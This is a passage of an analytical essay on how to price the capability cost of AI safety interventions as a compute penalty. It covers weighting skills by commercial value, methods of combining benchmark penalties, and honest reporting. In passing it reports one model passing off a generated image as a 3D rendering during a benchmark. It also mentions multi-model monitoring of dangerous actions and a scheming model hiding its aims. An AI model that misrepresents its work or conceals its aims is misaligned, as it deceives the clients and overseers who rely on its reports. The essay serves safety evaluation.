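
Wages seem to track willingness to pay, but only loosely. The choice between Opus and Sonnet also involves a bigger difference in quality than most interventions would cause, and it doesn't show how many customers would leave for a competitor.

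Individual users describe the same unevenness. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that Fable 5.2 won't be appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but is worth using for difficult, complex or long tasks. An intervention that eliminated Fable 5.2's advantage on those tasks would remove the main reason to buy it, even if most conversations went as well as before.

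### Data that could supply the weights

Several public sources have information on the value of different kinds of work. None measures what buyers would pay for a small improvement, but each could supply part of the calculation.

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, starts from the whole US economy. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, chose its tasks in four steps:

1. They took the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP.
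2. In each sector, they picked the mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages, nominally five per sector. An occupation qualified if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, according to a language model's classification and after weighting the tasks by their importance, relevance and frequency.
3. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 30 tasks for each of the 44 occupations, based on their own work.
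4. The researchers valued each task at the time it takes a person multiplied by the occupation's median hourly wage.

The 44 occupations together earn about $3 trillion a year, so they are a good source of wage weights. The average score doesn't use those weights, though. Every occupation has the same number of tasks, so each gets 2.3% of the weight whether it employs millions of people or a few thousand. A developer would have to reweight the results by each occupation's total wages.

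GDPval leaves out manual work, tasks that need proprietary software or a lot of unwritten knowledge, and anything that involves talking to other people. It also gives the model all the context at the start, whereas working out what the client wants is often a large part of a real job.

GDPval's grading method may be more useful for pricing an intervention than its wage data. Experts compare two pieces of work without knowing who made them and say which is better. Patwardhan and colleagues mostly compared models with people, but a developer could have the same kind of experts compare the treated model's work with the untreated model's. If the experts preferred each model's work about equally often, customers in that occupation would probably not notice the difference. Two experts agreed only 71% of the time, so buyers may miss many small losses.

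In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) at the consultancy SemiAnalysis reject GDP as a guide to which tasks matter. They argue that many tasks can't justify the price of a top model, so a benchmark for top models should cover the fields where extra ability is worth the most. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, quantitative trading and software engineering, and leaves out government and real estate. Their reasoning is close to the argument for willingness to pay, and it seems right for a developer whose main product is a frontier model. But they chose the fields by judgment, so GDPx is better for finding the skills that deserve a high weight than for calculating the weights.

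*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses prices that clients actually paid. Its 240 projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork, are worth about $144,000 in total. Human evaluators judge whether a reasonable client would accept the model's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Fable 5 at 15.8%, and in November Anthropic reported 41.3% for Fable 5.2.

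The headline figure counts every project equally, but Mazeika and colleagues also define a score called dollars earned, which weights each project by its price. The median project cost $200, while a few cost more than $10,000. A single $10,000 project makes up about 7% of the dollar total but only 0.4% of the headline figure. An intervention that affected a few expensive projects could therefore have a small effect on the headline figure and a large one on dollars earned.

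The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require dealing with people, that take time to show results, or that evaluators can't easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) attributes the index's lean towards multimedia work, such as animation and product design, to the need to judge results by eye. This mix of work is a poor match for a developer that earns most of its money from coding.

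It is also too small to detect modest losses, since the standard error is about 3 points at a success rate of 41%. Automated judges would make a larger test affordable, but the Center for AI Safety's automated judge gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, while human evaluators gave it 6.3%. The judge ranked the models well, so it might be good enough for comparing a treated model with its baseline. It would still need checking. In at least one project, GPT-5.5 passed off a generated image as a rendering of its 3D model, and a more honest model shouldn't get a lower score for declining to do that.

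The Anthropic Economic Index shows what people already use Claude for. In the latest edition, from June 2026, Anthropic (2026) classified what Claude produced in ordinary chats and in Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Explanations made up 17% of conversations, documents and reports 15%, guidance 11%, and code and other technical work about a sixth. Personal use made up around 35% of conversations on weekdays and just under 50% at weekends.

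These are shares of conversations rather than revenue. Among work conversations, building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. If customers paid the same rate for every token, the app conversation would bring in at least 15 times as much revenue as the explanation. But many users pay a flat subscription or nothing at all, so only the developer knows the real revenue figures. The index also covers only one company's users, and its main breakdown leaves out Claude Code, where much of the programming happens.

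Even within one profession, how often people use a skill can be a poor guide to its value. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026) describes a study in which data analysis made up 33.7% of researchers' Claude sessions. Surveyed scientists, however, rated generating ideas and gathering data as more important to their results. A developer that weighted skills by sessions could easily underweight the help that scientists would value most.

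Artificial Analysis publishes separate indexes for finance, law, healthcare, engineering and other fields. A developer that knows how much each industry spends could weight each index by the revenue it expects to lose in that industry. Many benchmarks appear in several indexes, so damage to one skill would count in more than one industry. That is reasonable if customers in all of those industries depend on that skill.

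### Usage changes with ability

One objection to all weights based on current customers is that people use models for what models can already do. In 2025 hardly anyone would have paid an agent to complete a freelance animation project unaided, so that skill would have had almost no weight, but an intervention that damaged it could have been expensive a year later.

The June survey of Claude users shows signs of the same effect. Managers made up 23% of respondents, but management tasks accounted for only 4% of sessions. Many respondents said that AI lacks judgment and management ability. If models improve at these, the 4% will understate their commercial value.

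A developer can partly correct for this by using the revenue it expects while the model is on sale. Wage data help because they cover work that people do now, whether or not any model can do it. They show the size of the possible market, but the developer still has to guess what share of it will go to models and how demanding buyers will be.

Weights also go out of date. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% to 19% of conversations, and the average wage for the work fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour. This was partly because coursework dropped seasonally and partly because programmers moved from the website to the API. Prices for human work are changing too. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* found larger budgets for freelance projects that involve AI.

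Changes in usage make it hard to compare interventions across years, but the weights can still be useful for a decision about the next model. If a developer publishes the penalty for each skill, anyone can recalculate the price with newer weights. The developer can also calculate the price with both last year's weights and this year's. If the two prices are close, the changes in usage don't matter much for the decision.

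### Customers who only want the best model

A fixed weight assumes that twice the capability loss drives away twice as many customers. This is wrong if customers buy whichever model is best. In that case, a developer that leads its rival by 3 points can lose 2 points and keep all its customers, but would lose them all if it lost 4 points.

Real customers differ in what they need and how carefully they compare. A simple way to represent this is to assume that the developer's share of customers, in a market with one rival, is

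share = σ(*k* × lead)

Here σ is the S-shaped function from the capability index, the lead is in points, and *k* measures how closely customers compare the two models.

| Customers | Share with a 3-point lead | After losing 2 points | After losing 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare loosely (*k* = 0.2) | 65% | 55% | 45% |
| Want only the best (*k* = 5) | 100% | 99% | 1% |

A fixed weight works well when customers compare models loosely, because losses are then nearly proportional to the penalty. If customers want only the best model, the developer should instead check whether the penalty is larger than its lead. The weight also depends on the competition. Under the formula, market share changes fastest when two models are level, so a developer with 50% of a market loses nearly three times as many customers as one with 90% from the same small drop in quality.

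Most markets for AI models probably include some customers who need the best model and others who don't. Mowshowitz cites Anthropic's advice to use Opus 5.5 for most tasks and Fable 5.2 only for the hardest, which would make no sense if every customer needed the best model available. But the difference can be large on difficult projects. Opus 5.5 scored about 21% on the Remote Labor Index, half as much as Fable 5.2. An intervention that lowered Fable 5.2 to that level would make about half of its successful projects unacceptable to a client.

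Some buyers also have an absolute standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee. An employer who won't delegate a task to the untreated model won't mind if the treated model is slightly worse at it. The same small loss could matter a great deal a year later, when the untreated model might just reach the standard and the treated one might just miss it. (The difference may not depend on how long the task takes people, since success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall with human working time, unlike in the software tasks behind METR's time horizons.)

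The loss of customers also depends on what competitors do. If every developer adopts the same intervention and their models lose the same amount of ability, nobody's lead changes and few customers have a reason to switch. The remaining commercial cost comes from people who decide to use AI less. An intervention that would be ruinous for one company to adopt alone could therefore be fairly cheap as an industry standard or a legal requirement.

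### Private revenue and social value

When a customer moves to an equally good rival, the developer loses a sale but the customer loses almost nothing, so commercial weights can greatly overstate the harm to society. If the customer moves to a less safe model, some of the intervention's benefit disappears, and commercial weights can miss that harm entirely.

Willingness to pay also depends on how much money people have. If the developer in the coding and translation example also answered health questions for free, a 60% penalty in medicine wouldn't change the intervention's commercial price, even though many of the users might have no doctor to ask. Skill at AI safety research also brings in little revenue relative to its importance.

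This is a serious objection to using commercial weights to decide whether an intervention is worth having. It is much weaker if the aim is to predict whether a company will adopt the intervention voluntarily, since the company will look at its own revenue. A government deciding whether to require the intervention should calculate a second, social price, with weights that include people who pay little or nothing. If the commercial price is high and the social price is low, there is a good case for regulation or a subsidy, because the main obstacle is competition between developers rather than real loss to users.

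### Confining the cost to a few tasks

A developer can also reduce the commercial loss by applying expensive safety measures only to the tasks that need them. It might have several models check every action that could do serious damage, such as changing the code that trains the next model, but not ordinary requests.

If the intervention multiplies the compute a task needs by *m* and applies to a share *f* of all computing, total compute rises by *f* × (*m* − 1). A hundredfold increase on 0.1% of the work adds about 10% to the total. That figure depends heavily on finding the right tasks. If the system also flags 1% of harmless work by mistake, the share rises to about 1.1% and the added compute to 109%.

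The calculation applies to inference compute. An intervention in training changes the whole model, so a developer who wanted to confine its effects to sensitive tasks would need to keep an untreated model for everything else. Fable 5's safeguards are similar in that they pass sensitive queries to a weaker model. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reports that Fable 5 still ranked at or near the top of independent tests when the weaker model answered in its place, but dropped significantly when testers counted refusals as failures. Giving customers a slightly worse answer seems to preserve much more of the product's value than giving them none.

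The share of tasks affected can still be a poor guide to the revenue at risk. Safety classifiers sometimes block the leading models in three of the eleven fields that Kan and colleagues chose for GDPx: cybersecurity, biology and alignment research. Customers in these fields may pay a lot for extra ability. If sensitive tasks make up 1% of usage but the customers who need them bring in 10% of revenue, and half of those customers leave, the developer loses 5% of its revenue.

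Confinement also works better against misuse than against scheming. A developer can list the kinds of requests that would help someone build a weapon, but a model that hides its aims could do damage during a task nobody thought to flag.

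## How are the task prices combined into one figure?

After leaving out the intended losses and choosing weights for the remaining skills, a developer still has to combine several compute penalties into one, and the result depends heavily on the method. When Shilov and colleagues removed biology by masking, the penalty was 38% on adjacent subjects and 5% on general knowledge. With equal weight on each, common methods give a combined figure from 21.5% to 38%.

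### Four ways to combine losses

A developer can:

- average the benchmark scores, then find the compute at which an untreated model has the same average;
- convert the loss on each task into compute, then average the results;
- use the largest penalty on any task;
- decide what a point on each task is worth, then find the compute at which an untreated model has the same total value.

In the earlier case, an intervention lowers two scores by 4 points each. If the tests are coding and law, and doubling training compute adds 8 points in coding and 2 in law, the penalties are 29% and 75%.

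| Method | Combined penalty | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Average the scores, then convert | 43% | 1.74 |
| Match total value (a law point is worth two coding points) | 50% | 2.00 |
| Average the penalties | 52% | 2.09 |
| Geometric mean of the retained shares | 58% | 2.38 |
| Average the compute multiples | 63% | 2.71 |
| Take the worst task | 75% | 4.00 |

Averaging the scores is the easiest method. The average falls by 4 points and a doubling adds 5 points on average, so the loss is 0.8 of a doubling. But this counts a point in law the same as a point in coding, and the size of a point depends on how the test was built. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, changed tasks in ways that shouldn't affect which model is better, such as replacing some of the correct answers with random ones. The overall rankings often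 changed considerably, most of all on benchmarks where the model rankings varied most from task to task.

In the example, answering half of the law questions at random would halve both the loss in law and the gain in law from doubling compute. The law penalty would still be 75%, but the penalty based on average scores would fall from 43% to 37%. Converting each task's loss to compute before averaging avoids this problem, although a noisier test still makes the conversion less precise.

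### Which average to use

A developer who converts each task first can then take an arithmetic or a geometric mean. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the penalties divided by the number of tasks. For the geometric mean, the developer multiplies the retained compute shares and takes the root that matches the number of tasks, such as the cube root for three. If the tasks have unequal weights, the developer raises each share to the power of its weight before multiplying.

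The geometric mean treats gains and losses consistently. Suppose an intervention halves the effective compute on one task and doubles it on another, so the retained shares are 0.5 and 2. The penalties are 50% and −100%, which average −25%, so the treated model looks 25% better. Measured against the treated model, the untreated one has shares of 2 and 0.5, so it also looks 25% better. Averaging the multiples (the reciprocals of the shares) makes each model look 20% worse than the other. The geometric mean of the shares is 1 in both directions, so neither model has a penalty.

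The geometric mean also gives more weight to severe losses. *VAHBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated video, uses it for this reason. Its example compares three scores of 0.6 with scores of 1, 0.75 and 0.05. Both sets have an arithmetic mean of 0.6, but their geometric means are 0.6 and 0.335. The effect can be large in practice. In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), GPT-5's scores on ten cognitive abilities average 58%, but a measure that penalises unevenness gives 24%.

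The disadvantage of the geometric mean is that one extreme value can dominate it. If any retained share is zero, the mean is zero, whatever the other shares are. *The Token Efficiency Index* (2026), which compares how efficiently organisations use AI, replaces zeros with one billionth. This keeps the calculation from breaking down, but two perfect scores and one replaced zero still combine to only 0.001. For a compute penalty, a better floor is the share of compute used by the smallest untreated model, because the data don't support reliable estimates below it. The developer can then report the penalty as "at least" the calculated figure.

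The same paper suggests calculating both means, since a large difference between them shows that a strong result on one task is obscuring a weak one on another. A developer probably should do this, as it takes little work.

Lifland, Becker and Campos combined compute figures in much the same way in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, though for improvements instead of losses. To get one compute-equivalent gain for an "average task", they divided benchmarks into about five important groups, such as mathematics, coding and question answering. If a technique helped in only two groups, they counted two fifths of its gain. For example, they put the gain from teaching a model to use a web browser at 20 for question answering and 8 for the average task.

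Their shortcut gives a result close to the arithmetic mean over the five groups, which would be 8.6 with a gain of 1 (no change) in the other three. The geometric mean would be only 3.3. The shortcut fails for small gains. If a technique doubled effective compute in one group and changed nothing elsewhere, the shortcut would give 2/5, or 0.4, which means a loss. Lifland and colleagues call their adjustments ad hoc and recommend running experiments on the tasks that matter rather than relying on an average task.

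### The worst task

Taking the largest penalty avoids the need for weights. If treated and untreated models improve with compute at the same rate, the corresponding multiple of training compute would be enough to restore every skill. In the coding and law example, that is 4 times the compute.

But the rule counts only one task, so improving the result on any other task has no effect, as *VAHBench* points out about minimum scores. A developer could reduce the coding penalty from 29% to zero and the price would still be 75%.

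Using the largest penalty also becomes less reliable as the developer adds tests. Suppose 20 tasks all have a true penalty of 5%, and each measurement has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The largest measured penalty will typically be about 20%, purely because of noise. A developer who ran more tests would therefore report a higher price for the same intervention. The rule works best with a short list of skills that the model must keep and an accurate test for each.

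### Matching total value

The remaining method is based on the value of the model's skills. To find the compute penalty on a single task, we look for an untreated model that performs equally well. With many tasks, we can look for one that is equally valuable overall.

Suppose an untreated model trained with compute *C* has this performance on task *i*:

performance = a_i + s_i log *C*

Here s_i measures how quickly performance on the task improves with compute. Let *C*_i be the compute at which an untreated model matches the treated model on task *i*, and let w_i be the value of one point on that task. The derivation has four steps:

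1. The treated model's total value is Σ w_i (a_i + s_i log *C*_i), where Σ means the sum over all tasks.
2. An untreated model trained with compute *C*\* has a total value of Σ w_i (a_i + s_i log *C*\*).
3. Set the two totals equal. The a_i terms cancel, which leaves log *C*\* × Σ w_i s_i = Σ w_i s_i log *C*_i.
4. Divide by Σ w_i s_i:

log *C*\* = Σ w_i s_i log *C*_i / Σ w_i s_i

This is a geometric mean of the matched computes, with weights w_i s_i. The geometric mean follows from matching total value whenever performance rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, which is a better reason to use it than its consistency. Each task's weight is the value the model gains there when compute rises by a fixed proportion, so equal weights are correct if doubling compute adds the same value on every task.

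A simpler version of the formula is

doublings lost = value lost / value gained per doubling

In the example, a coding point is worth 1 and a law point is worth 2. The intervention loses 4 coding points and 4 law points, which is 4 + 2 × 4 = 12 units of value. Doubling compute adds 8 coding points and 2 law points, which is 8 + 2 × 2 = 12. The loss therefore equals one doubling, a penalty of 50%. If a point is worth the same on every task, the method gives the same answer as averaging the scores.

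A task that responds little to compute has a small s_i, so its own compute price counts for less in the total. This is very useful when a task hardly responds at all. Suppose the intervention also takes 4 points off a poetry score, and a doubling of compute adds only 0.1 points there. On its own, the poetry loss is equivalent to 40 doublings, or about a trillion times the compute. With a point worth the same on all three tasks, the methods give:

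| Method | Doublings lost | Compute multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Equal geometric mean of the three tasks | 14.2 | about 18,000 |
| Match total value | 1.19 | 2.3 |
| Worst task | 40 | about a trillion |

The poetry loss still counts when we match total value. It raises the combined loss from 0.80 to 1.19 doublings, because 4 points on poetry are worth as much as 4 points on any other task. But the trillion-fold figure, which mostly reflects how little compute helps with poetry, gets a low weight.

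In the earlier coding and translation example, the fall in customers' spending during the trial already combines the value of a point with the number of points lost, so it estimates w_i s_i rather than the weight w_i alone. Multiplying it by s_i would count the response to compute twice.

The straight line fits poorly for large losses and near the ends of a benchmark's range. The developer can avoid it by calculating each untreated model's total value directly, fitting one curve of total value against compute, and finding where the treated model's total falls on that curve. This needs the same training runs as the separate conversions.

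The derivation works for prediction loss as well as scores. On the scaling curves that Shilov and colleagues fitted, the negative logarithm of the loss rises linearly with log *C*, and its slope, s_i, is the steepness b. The weight w_i is then the value of a given percentage reduction in the loss.

### The Wikipedia penalties combined

Here are the combined prices for the biology experiment, with half of the weight on adjacent subjects and half on general knowledge:

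| Method of combining | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average the penalties | 21.5% | −1.5% | 26% |
| Geometric mean | 23% | −1% | 38% |
| Average the multiples | 25% | −1% | 49% |
| Worst task | 38% | 7% | 67% |

For masking, the geometric mean is √(0.62 × 0.95) = 0.77, a penalty of 23%. The three averages barely differ for masking but differ a lot for the strict filter. That filter improved general knowledge (a penalty of −15%), and in the arithmetic mean, this gain offsets much of the damage to medicine and chemistry.

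Equal geometric weights assume that a doubling of compute is worth the same on both tests. If general knowledge improved faster with compute, it would deserve more weight. The curves of Held and colleagues have slopes of 0.098 for science and 0.146 for the humanities. If those slopes applied here, and a given percentage reduction in loss were equally valuable on both tests, the weights would be 40% and 60%, and masking's price would be 20%.

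The table leaves out biology because masking was meant to remove that capability. Counting it as an equal third task would raise masking's price from 23% to 82% with a geometric mean, or to 47% with an arithmetic mean. The 82% depends heavily on masking's biology penalty of 99%, which is a rough estimate. If the true penalty were 99.9%, the combined price would be 92%. With the smallest untreated model as a floor, it would be at least 78%.

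### Where the cheaper method changes

Whether masking or the strict filter is cheaper depends on how much a developer cares about adjacent subjects. Masking has penalties of 38% (adjacent) and 5% (general), and the strict filter has 67% and −15%. If *w* is the weight on adjacent subjects, their average penalties are equal when

38*w* + 5(1 − *w*) = 67*w* − 15(1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 20/49, or about 41%. With a geometric mean, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the retained shares and gives about 23%. With an average of the multiples, it gives about 11%. The strict filter is cheaper below these weights and masking is cheaper above them.

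So two developers who both put 30% of the weight on adjacent subjects could choose different methods only because they used different averages. The strict filter has the lower figure under the arithmetic mean (9.6%, compared with 14.9% for masking), but masking has the lower figure under the geometric mean (16.4%, compared with 20.9% for the strict filter). I'd trust the geometric result more, for the reasons above, provided the weights measure the value of a doubling of compute.

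The weak filter has a lower combined compute figure than masking at any weight, and a lower one than the strict filter unless adjacent subjects get less than about 4% of the weight (8% with an arithmetic mean). The choice between masking and strict filtering therefore matters mainly to a developer who thinks the weak filter removes too little biology.

### Equal value without equal skills

At a combined price of 23%, training the masked model with 1.30 times the compute would not restore all of its capabilities. If the treated and untreated curves are parallel, the extra compute raises the retained share on general knowledge from 0.95 to 1.24, so the model does better on history than the original untreated one. The share on adjacent subjects rises only from 0.62 to 0.81, so the model is still worse at medicine. Restoring medicine would take 1.61 times the original compute.

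This follows from matching *total* value, because extra general knowledge makes up for missing medical knowledge in the calculation. That is reasonable if the same people use both and would accept the exchange. It is much less reasonable if doctors lose and historians gain, since the historians' gain doesn't help the doctors.

The poetry example is more extreme. With 2.3 times the compute, the treated model would have the same total value as the untreated one, but it would recover only about 0.1 of the 4 points it lost in poetry. The rest of the recovered value would come from coding and law. If a developer needs to preserve a skill, they should set a separate minimum for it. A weighted average can't guarantee that minimum, whatever the weights, because a large enough gain in other skills can always offset the loss.

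### Different users and different weights

No single combined price will be right for everyone, even if the task prices are measured perfectly. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) made this argument about leaderboards, which rank language models by accuracy, in *Utility is in the Eye of the User*. They treated model users as consumers in economics, each with a utility function that gives the benefit from a model's accuracy, speed, size and other properties. Because these functions differ, no ranking can satisfy every user.

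One recommendation is to publish the separate measurements so that users can apply their own weights and exclude any model that fails a minimum requirement. For an alignment intervention, a hospital could reject any version with a medical penalty above 10%, whatever its combined figure. A history publisher could put nearly all of its weight on general knowledge, which would give the strict filter a low combined figure.

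Ethayarajh and Jurafsky suggested estimating one utility function for each group of users with similar needs. This could be done by asking users what they would pay for an improvement, or by finding the weights that explain which models they choose. Their choices can be misleading if they don't know enough about the alternatives.

Ma, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Dynaboard*, built a leaderboard on these ideas. Its combined score, the Dynascore, converts speed, memory use, fairness and robustness into points of accuracy. For memory, the conversion works like this:

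1. Put the models in order of accuracy.
2. For each neighbouring pair, divide the difference in memory saved by the difference in accuracy, ignoring the sign.
3. Average these ratios to get an exchange rate. If the rate is 0.5 gigabytes per point, saving a gigabyte is worth 2 points of accuracy.

The leaderboard then takes a weighted average, and users can change the weights. On a test of recognising positive and negative opinions, the three most accurate models ranked highest under the default weights. Raising the weights on speed and memory meant that FastText, a small, fast model, replaced T5 in third place, although FastText scored 53 for accuracy and T5 scored 73.

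The exchange rate reflects the trade-offs between capabilities in existing models, which aren't necessarily the trade-offs users want. It also changes as people add models. The scaling slope s_i in the compute formula doesn't capture what people want either, since it only measures how many points a developer would gain in law or coding by doubling compute. Developers have to set the value of those points through w_i, whether they base it on revenue, social value or something else.

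Ma and colleagues combined measurements within each task but chose not to combine tasks, partly because some tasks are more closely related than others, which can bias an average over them. As with a capability index, a subject with several similar tests gets extra weight. Setting a weight for each group of similar tests, then dividing it among them, prevents this.

### Counting wins instead of averaging

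A developer comparing several interventions could try to avoid weights by counting how often each one beats the others. Zhang and Hardt studied benchmarks that rank models this way. They treated tasks as voters and models as candidates, and showed that these benchmarks share the problems of voting systems.

Their example works just as well with three interventions, X, Y and Z, and nine tasks. On four tasks the order from best to worst is X, Y, Z. On three it is Y, Z, X, and on two it is Z, X, Y. Counting every pairwise win, X and Y tie with 10 each and Z has 7. Now add a fourth intervention that is worse than Y on every task but sometimes better than X. Nobody would choose it over Y, yet it can break the tie. In their example, Y ends with 19 wins and X with 16. (Zhang and Hardt print 17 for X, which doesn't affect the result.)

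This is an instance of Arrow's impossibility theorem, a result from the theory of voting. With at least three tasks and three models, no method based only on rankings can handle every possible pattern of rankings while meeting three conditions:

- if every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall result;
- the order of two models doesn't depend on which other models are included;
- no single task decides the result by itself.

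*Beyond Arrow* (2026) describes a solution that allows only certain patterns of rankings. This could work if, for instance, the interventions differed only in strictness and each task had a best level of strictness, with results getting steadily worse on either side. A comparison between filtering and masking may not fit this pattern.

Compute penalties avoid the problem in a simpler way because they include the size of each loss as well as the ranking. Adding a fourth intervention doesn't change the average penalty of X or Y. But the developer then needs to weight the tasks, so the disagreement about what matters remains.

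### Choosing tasks by purpose

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), its policy for managing catastrophic risks, is a useful precedent for choosing tests to suit the combined figure's purpose. Under that version, Anthropic had to decide whether a new model was "notably more capable" than the last one it had tested comprehensively and, if so, test the new model comprehensively too.

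A model could qualify by being "notably more performant on automated tests in risk-relevant domains", which the policy defined as an increase of at least 4 times in "Effective Compute". An increase of *K* times meant that the model improved on the relevant tasks as much as if Anthropic had multiplied the earlier model's training compute by *K*. The calculation is the same as for a compute penalty, except that it measures an improvement.

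Anthropic planned to track this figure with a weighted combination of datasets relevant to its risk thresholds, such as coding and science. Leaving out unrelated skills makes sense, because an improvement in poetry would be weak evidence about the risk of a weapon. Anthropic gave no weights or formula in the policy and called the method an open research question. The policy had a separate trigger for six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, measured in calendar time because Anthropic had no good way to convert them to compute.

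The purpose of the figure should affect how the task prices are combined, as well as which tasks are chosen. Suppose a new model improves as much in coding as it would with 12 times the compute, and doesn't improve in science at all. With equal weights, the geometric mean is about 3.5, below the trigger of 4. But such a trigger should detect a large jump in one dangerous skill, so taking the largest increase would be safer. For the commercial price of an intervention, an average is usually more sensible.

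Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 2026, no longer has the effective-compute trigger. The term "Effective Compute" remains only in its history of changes. Anthropic now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than any model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The policy doesn't define "significantly more capable" as a multiple of compute.

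A footnote about the pace of AI progress still uses a similar idea, multiplying a threefold increase in compute by a threefold improvement in algorithms to get a ninefold "effective scaleup". This is an illustration, and no part of the policy depends on calculating it for a particular model. The older version is still a good example of how to choose tests for a purpose, though it never settled how to combine them.

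### Reporting the price

These choices give a developer many ways to make an intervention's compute price look low, even without false figures. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) draws on another result from voting theory, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which implies that no reasonable method of combining rankings is immune to manipulation, so the practical question is how hard manipulation is. A combined compute price is very easy to manipulate if the developer can choose the tests after seeing the results.

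Suppose again that an intervention has a true penalty of 5% on each of 20 tasks, and that each measured penalty has a standard error of 8 percentage points. About five of the tests will show no loss by chance. The developer could accurately publish only those results and claim that the intervention had no penalty.

Adding tests can mislead as much as leaving them out. Masking's geometric price is 23% with one test of adjacent subjects and one of general knowledge. Adding four more general tests, each with a 5% penalty, lowers the equally weighted average over all six to about 12%, although the damage to medicine is the same.

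Honest researchers can produce the same bias. Lifland and colleagues warn that papers on improvements tend to feature the tasks where a technique works best, so a simple average of published gains is probably too high. Papers on an alignment intervention could similarly feature the tasks where it does the least harm, which would make the published price too low.

Three practices would prevent most of this:

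1. Before training, publish the tests, the intended losses, the weights and the method of combining the results. Say in advance how to treat failed tests and tasks that hardly respond to compute.
2. Run every listed test on both the treated and untreated models. Publish each score, each task price and its margin of error, including gains and results that turned out too noisy to use.
3. Calculate the combined price over a range of plausible weights.

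An outside tester can make the second step more credible. On Dynaboard, developers submit the model itself and the platform runs it on every test set, so they can't report only their best results.

Here are the geometric prices for the Wikipedia experiment over a fairly wide range of weights:

| Weight on adjacent subjects | Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 15% | −5% | 16% |
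| 50% | 23% | −1% | 38% |
| 75% | 31% | 3% | 55% |

Across the whole range of weights, the weak filter has the lowest combined figure, followed by masking and then the strict filter, though masking and the strict filter are very close at the lowest weight. Readers can therefore accept the ranking without agreeing on the exact weights. If the ranking did change within the range, the developer should report the weight at which it changed, because that is where disagreement about values affects the decision.

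Publishing every task price also limits how far the combined figure can be wrong. Any average of masking's 5% and 38% falls between those two numbers, whatever the weights. These limits are reliable only if the tests cover enough skills. If somebody later finds a 60% penalty on an untested skill, the upper limit was too low.

The developer should publish such discoveries too, but separately from the price it promised to calculate, and add the new test to the list for the next model.
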